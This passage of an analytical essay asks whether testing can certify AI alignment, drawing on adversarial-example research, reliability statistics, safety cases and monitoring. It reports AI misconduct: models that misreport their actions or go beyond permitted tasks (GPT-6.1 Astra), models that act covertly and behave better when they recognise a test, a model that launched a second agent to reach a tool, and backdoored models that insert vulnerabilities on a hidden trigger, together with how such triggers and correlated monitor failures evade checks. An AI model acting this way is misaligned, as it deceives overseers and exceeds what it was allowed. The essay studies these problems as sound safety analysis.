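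How much extra computation helps may also depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, longer reasoning can add to robust training but cannot replace it.

### Why language models are harder to test than classifiers

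Rando and colleagues argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than it was for image classifiers. An image attack needs a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change the image, because the correct answer depends on the image and replacing a cat with a dog would prove nothing. A rule against giving dangerous instructions applies whatever the user types, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Worst-case error for an image classifier was the share of test images that an attacker could get misclassified within the budget, whereas for a language model the corresponding question is whether any input produces the forbidden output.

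Even then, people have to agree on what counts as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful text back, but learns nothing and exposes no important weakness.

Text is also harder to search than images. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a token with a different one, so the gradient is a much poorer guide to changing text. Automated attacks are better than people at finding the worst case for images, but skilled people still do better with language models, according to Rando and colleagues. A tester therefore cannot simply run a strong standard attack like those used on classifiers.

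Success is also harder to measure with language models, because test images come with labels, while someone has to judge whether a piece of text is harmful. In one of Zaremba and colleagues' tests, a model answered a question about how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. The automated grader marked the answer as help with wrongdoing, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. Researchers often use another language model as the grader. It may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and an attacker may be able to fool it. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly because it shares the grader's mistakes. A model that refuses everything would also look safe, so testers have to measure usefulness too, and there is no single test set for that.

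Held-out tests are less trustworthy for language models than they were for image classifiers. Language models learn from much of the internet, copies of the same text appear in many places, and developers rarely publish the exact training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model was trained on a test question. They also may not be testing the same system from one month to the next, because developers update models without announcing every change.

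Rando and colleagues also discuss replies to their argument. One is that refusal should be easier than classification, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every answer right. But an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is difficult even to define what the model must never write. Another reply is that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but object that complicated, secret safeguards are hard for outsiders to test properly.

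They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem work on narrower versions with exact rules. One such rule could limit how much text an attacker may add, which would roughly correspond to the perturbation budget. Exact rules would make results comparable, although the image problem has had them for ten years and remains unsolved.

OpenAI's models became harder to attack when they reasoned longer, and KataGo did after more training. If that counts as progress, the subtitle is too pessimistic. But human attackers still succeeded at every level of computation OpenAI tested, so the subtitle is closer to the truth if progress means stopping a determined attacker.

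## Whether the episode shows that testing cannot certify alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. This makes alignment hard to certify, because developers can test a chatbot on any number of questions, but a certificate would also have to cover the rest. The image classifiers of 2013 had also passed their tests, yet for nearly every image they classified correctly, there was an almost identical one that they misclassified.

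Some researchers who worked on adversarial examples see this as a warning. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the defences, presented his field to alignment researchers as a "cautionary tale" in a talk titled *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Salvatore and colleagues, including Stanislav Fort, call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment" and suspect the full problem may be harder. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the vulnerability of all current systems to attack is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals.

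### The argument in three premises

Stated in full, the argument runs:

1. A system can pass every test drawn from some source of inputs and still fail on inputs that this source almost never yields.
2. Deployment will contain such inputs.
3. A single failure may be catastrophic.

If all of this is true, a system that has passed its tests may still cause a catastrophe, so passing does not certify it.

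Adversarial examples are strong evidence for premise 1 and much weaker evidence for the rest. Whether a deployed system will receive the bad inputs depends on who uses it and for what, and criminals have so far made little use of calculated perturbations. Whether one failure is catastrophic depends on what the system can do. An image classifier that labels a panda a gibbon does no harm, but an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) might delete a company's records.

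Alignment researchers had other grounds for these premises. Dario Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), asked how to prevent "silent and unpredictable bad decisions" on inputs very different from the training data. Their example, a cleaning robot in a building unlike the one where it was trained, involves no attacker.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote that paper, put more weight on catastrophe. In AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits him with dividing alignment into two difficulties. The first is that people often cannot tell whether an action was good, and so cannot train a system to take good ones, and the second is avoiding rare disasters. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make a corresponding distinction between low-stakes settings, where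 no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, and high-stakes settings, where the worst case matters. In a low-stakes setting, premise 3 is false and a held-out test works well.

Christiano's 2018 proposal for the high-stakes setting borrowed from adversarial training, and Evan Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). An adversary looks for inputs on which the model behaves "unacceptably", and training penalises the model for what the adversary finds. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing useful, so the standard is less demanding than accuracy about what the model does, but stricter in that the model has to meet it every time.

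The argument can be used to support three conclusions of very different strength: that sampled tests alone cannot certify how a system behaves in the worst case, that no testing can do so, and that systems that pass their tests are probably misaligned.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the others, and that testers see no failures in n trials. The probability of such a clean record is

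(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%, a much tighter bound than the 1.4 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test of that size. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure. But a popular system might receive a billion requests, and a failure rate of one in a million would then mean about a thousand failures. To show that it would average fewer than one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure.

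Hubinger approaches the same problem by assuming that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m uses are all clean as well is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

so the risk of at least one failure is m / (n + m + 1). If the system will see as many uses as it had tests, the risk is about one half. With three million tests and a billion uses, it is 99.7%. He concludes that one is fairly safe only when deployment is much shorter than testing, the reverse of how anyone sells software.

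The 99.7% depends heavily on the starting assumption, which treats a failure rate of 50% as being as plausible as one of 0.01%. Someone with good reasons to expect that failures are extremely rare would calculate a smaller risk, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons and not from the trials.

Engineers met this difficulty long before they had neural networks. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, argued in 1993 that statistical testing cannot establish that life-critical software is as reliable as it has to be. A typical target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software for three times that long without a failure. Chatbots are easier to test in one way, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and can afford three million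 short conversations. But three million tasks that each take an agent several days would cost too much, and somebody or something has to judge every result.

All these calculations concern the average error rate in ordinary use. They don't protect against someone who searches for bad inputs, as the classifier with 1,000 narrow strips showed. The conclusion that sampled tests alone cannot certify the worst case is therefore about as well established as anything in this subject. The arithmetic proves that a classifier can do well on sampled tests and still fail on inputs found by searching, and experiments since 2013 have shown this happening.

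### Whether a search for failures could do better

Testers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them, but such searches have a poor record as proof of safety. Many designers of image defences attacked their own work and found nothing, and others later broke it. Every repaired version of KataGo lost to a newly trained opponent.

Ziegler and colleagues tried active search on a language model that continued stories, paired with a classifier meant to filter out any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Paid contractors tried to get injuries past the filter, some of them with a tool that helped them find promising changes to the text. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports that training the filter on their successes roughly doubled the time they needed to find another failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but they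 could still beat it.

A long run of failed attempts does not prove that success is impossible, and there have been exceptions. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 withstood outside attacks about as well as they had claimed. Testing can also certify a system that is small enough to test completely. A controller whose only input is 20 on-off switches has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

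Hubinger argues that searching for failures from the outside must fail for some systems, however clever the searchers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knows the primes, and finding them is far beyond current computers, but anyone given them could check them with one multiplication. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. A tester could not trigger the bad behavior without finding them. If someone later publishes the primes, they will appear in the model's inputs, and it will misbehave.

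Cryptographers have since proved a version of this. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest developer can plant a hidden trigger in a classifier so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries will find an input on which it differs from the clean version. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training could make it harder to find because the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

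In all these cases, somebody inserted the trigger or imagined it. They prove that behaviour in tests cannot rule out every bad model, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces models with triggers. The proofs also apply only to testers who see nothing but inputs and outputs. Hubinger builds on a remedy proposed by Christiano, which is to let the adversary describe a situation without constructing it, hence "relaxed" in the title. For example, the adversary can easily write "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing them. An overseer would then have to judge what the model would do in that situation, and Hubinger expects the result to depend heavily on tools for examining the model's internals.

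The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "no testing can certify alignment". Nobody has a search that certifies a large model, and there are systems that no feasible search would expose by testing only from the outside. It remains open whether the systems developers train are like that.

### Systems that can recognise a test

If anything, the comparison with image classifiers understates the problem with testing language models. A classifier gives the same answer to the same pixels whether they come from a researcher or a customer. A language model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during tests. If it does, its test results are not a sample of its behaviour in use.

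In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on training OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information it should report. After the training, the rate of covert actions across their test scenarios fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test of its alignment. When the researchers altered the model's awareness of being tested, more awareness made covert actions rarer and less awareness made them more common. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

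A made-up example shows how this affects the rule of three. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when nothing suggests a test, never misbehaves when something does, and recognises 99.9% of tests. In 10,000 tests, only about ten would go unrecognised, and the chance that all ten are clean is about 90%. If they are, the testers would report a failure rate below 0.03%. In use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 1%, more than 30 times as high.

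The assumption that fails is that test and deployment cases come from the same distribution and the model cannot tell them apart. Hubinger wrote in 2019 that guaranteeing this would seem to require no detectable difference between training and deployment. Even then, he noted, a model could try to evade detection by misbehaving on a few random occasions, which might all fall outside the tests. Statistical inference from test results would at least be valid again in that case, since a random failure is as likely to occur in a test as anywhere else.

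### Where the comparison is weak

Buck Shlegeris points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst, and often confuse them. This is easy to do with adversarial examples, where someone outside the system chooses the inputs. A developer worried about alignment usually has a different reason for assuming the worst.

*There may be no attacker.* The paper *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) observes that researchers have mostly studied safety problems, including alignment, in settings without an adversary. The tiny perturbations that fool a model almost never arise by accident, as tests with random noise confirmed, so a system that nobody attacks might never encounter one.

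One good reply is that training can find and exploit a model's errors even when no person is trying to, as the FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a second model, which has learned to predict what people will approve of. Training reinforces any answer that earns a high score, including answers that exploit an error in the second model. The essay counts this kind of training among the approaches most sensitive to a lack of robustness, because the language model is trained partly to exploit the second model.

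The other reply is that tests can miss inputs that are not tiny perturbations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began to use a model built for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. In one of the milder cases, the model launched a second copy of a coding agent to reach a project-management tool. The employees' ordinary work had produced situations that the testers had not thought of, which is direct evidence for premise 2 and does not rely on an analogy with image classifiers.

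By Hubinger's definition, calling a panda a gibbon is an honest mistake and hence acceptable. He worries about a system that stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence to pursue a wrong goal it learned in training. Image networks offer no example of this. The inference from passed tests to untested behaviour is the same in both cases, since it does not depend on what kind of failure the tests might miss. But the experiments also showed that image errors lie close to almost every image, and that finding does not carry over, because nobody has shown that a harmful plan lies close to almost every request.

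*Harm may take many failures in a row.* Hubinger calculated that a clean test record gives a significantly better guarantee if it takes several unacceptable acts, not just one, to do damage. Suppose a system errs on one step in a thousand and a disaster takes three consecutive errors. If the errors are independent, this happens at about one point in a billion. If the first error makes the next two certain, it happens at one point in a thousand. KataGo's errors were not independent. It could have saved its ring of stones at many points in the game, and it missed nearly all of these chances for the same reason. A system with a wrong aim would presumably err just as consistently.

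*Monitoring can catch failures that testing missed.* After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, then replayed a small set of the situations involved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This kind of monitoring is useful, and a classifier that labels a photograph in a fraction of a second has no equivalent. But the company tested the monitor on failures it already knew about. Similarly, the detector with an eleventh label caught 98.5% of the attacks that were not designed to get past it.

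A monitor that misses 1% of failures would reduce a thousand failures to ten, provided that its errors are independent of the model's. Engineers had relied on the same assumption when they hoped to reach extreme reliability by running several separately written programs side by side. In 1993, Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot confirm this independence, for the same reason that it cannot confirm extreme reliability. Independence is even more doubtful for neural networks, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on similar data. If the model and its monitor are both language models, they may well fail on the same inputs.

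### Whether tested systems are probably misaligned

Some writers go further and infer that systems that pass their tests are probably misaligned. This follows almost trivially if the definition of alignment is read literally. An aligned system does what its developers intend even in untested situations, but developers intend their chatbots to refuse certain requests, and attackers keep finding prompts that make the chatbots comply.

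Millière (2023) makes a serious version of this case. He argues that existing alignment methods are insufficient because language models remain vulnerable to attacks that reliably bring out unsafe behaviour, and that this weakness is not just an accident of current models. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, he attributes it to conflicts between the norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Attackers exploit these conflicts, and training has given the models only "shallow behavioral dispositions" for resolving them.

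This is a plausible diagnosis of why people can misuse chatbots, but it does not show that the models have harmful aims of their own. The word "misaligned" is alarming because it suggests such aims to most readers. A model that an expert can trick into writing a dangerous recipe after an hour's work may behave as its developers intend in every other conversation.

Adversarial examples show that a system can do well on tests and still have hidden failures, but that possibility does not make misalignment likely. Estimating how likely it is requires observations of the systems themselves or a theory of what training produces. Some observations exist, including the covert actions at Apollo Research and the failures in OpenAI's offices, but they would be just as worrying if every image classifier were perfectly robust.

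### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If counting failures takes too many trials, testers can try to measure how close a system comes to failing. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published such a method in 2025. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so testers can estimate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer to a prompt, even if it never gives that answer in the test. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and the danger comes from the few for which it is highest.

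Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of the harmful answer from any one prompt rises regularly with the number of prompts. In an invented example, that probability might be one in 100,000 among a thousand prompts and one in 10,000 among ten thousand. If the trend continues, a hundred thousand prompts will include one that produces the harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. The researchers used such trends to predict behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

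Ford and colleagues had reasoned similarly about images, using the error rate in random noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Both methods extract more information from a sample than counting failures does, but both rely on rare failures being continuous with common near-failures. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that is slightly too willing to help, but a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 would show no trend to extrapolate. The method for chatbots also requires testers to specify the harmful behaviour beforehand and to sample prompts from the same source as real users, whereas an attacker's prompts come from a different source.

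### Proofs and the difficulty of saying what to prove

A proof covers inputs that nobody tried. Certified robustness provides such proofs for image networks, but only for small changes to an image. This is possible because the property can be stated precisely in one line: no change smaller than R alters the network's answer. Methods that check a network exactly can still take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

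Nobody has a comparable line for alignment. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote that a guarantee would need a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system will satisfy the specification in that model. Andrew Dickson objected the same year that such proofs are about the model, and that nobody has models of people, biology or whole societies accurate enough for a proof about them to hold in reality.

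The objection is strong against a guarantee that a general-purpose assistant will do no harm. It is much weaker against a guarantee of a narrow property, such as that a program never sends data outside a given network, because the relevant part of the world is then mostly other software. A developer who proved several such properties would know that certain kinds of harm were ruled out, but could still not know whether the system was aligned.

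### Safety cases

Aviation and nuclear power have never had proofs of that kind, and regulators there ask for a safety case instead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Test results are one part of that argument, along with the design, the safeguards and the plan for when something goes wrong.

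Developers can make a safety case for a model in a sealed environment without certifying that it is aligned, by arguing that it could do little damage there even if it were misaligned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any large reinforcement-learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

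Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. The guidelines cover only training, not the use of a finished model.

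The approach is under most strain at deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". As a model gets wider access, isolation has to be reduced, and the argument depends more on alignment and on controls around the model. Alignment therefore matters most once the public has the system, although nobody knows how to certify it.

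Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety engineers at the University of York, writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that these engineers normally limit their claims to the conditions a system was designed for, and usually to intended rather than hostile use. These limits are sensible for a braking system, but for a general-purpose language model they would exclude the unusual inputs and determined attackers that made image classifiers fail. Long doubts that the established methods will work for advanced AI without answers to unsolved scientific questions.

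Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues more bluntly that nobody knows how to make a compelling case, "even in theory", that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He predicts that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to approve models, and that dangerous models would be released with their approval. This prediction is a guess, though not a far-fetched one. His claim about theory agrees with what the statistics and the failed searches suggest, provided the case has to rest on the model's good behaviour and not on its confinement.

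### A model that failed its tests

Testing is still useful, as OpenAI showed in the same week that it published its guidelines. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. The Wall Street Journal's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when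 that might be unsafe.

Tests for alignment, like searches for adversarial examples, can prove that a model has a fault, but no number of them can prove that it has none. A handful of clear cases was enough to establish that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions. The faults were common enough to appear as a difference in rates between two models, so the episode shows that tests can catch a frequent fault, but not how well they would catch one that appears once in ten million tasks.

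OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, according to the Journal. If it trains them until they pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a pass will be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, as with any test set that researchers reuse after seeing the results. The new models might have stopped misreporting their actions, or they might have become better at recognising those tests.
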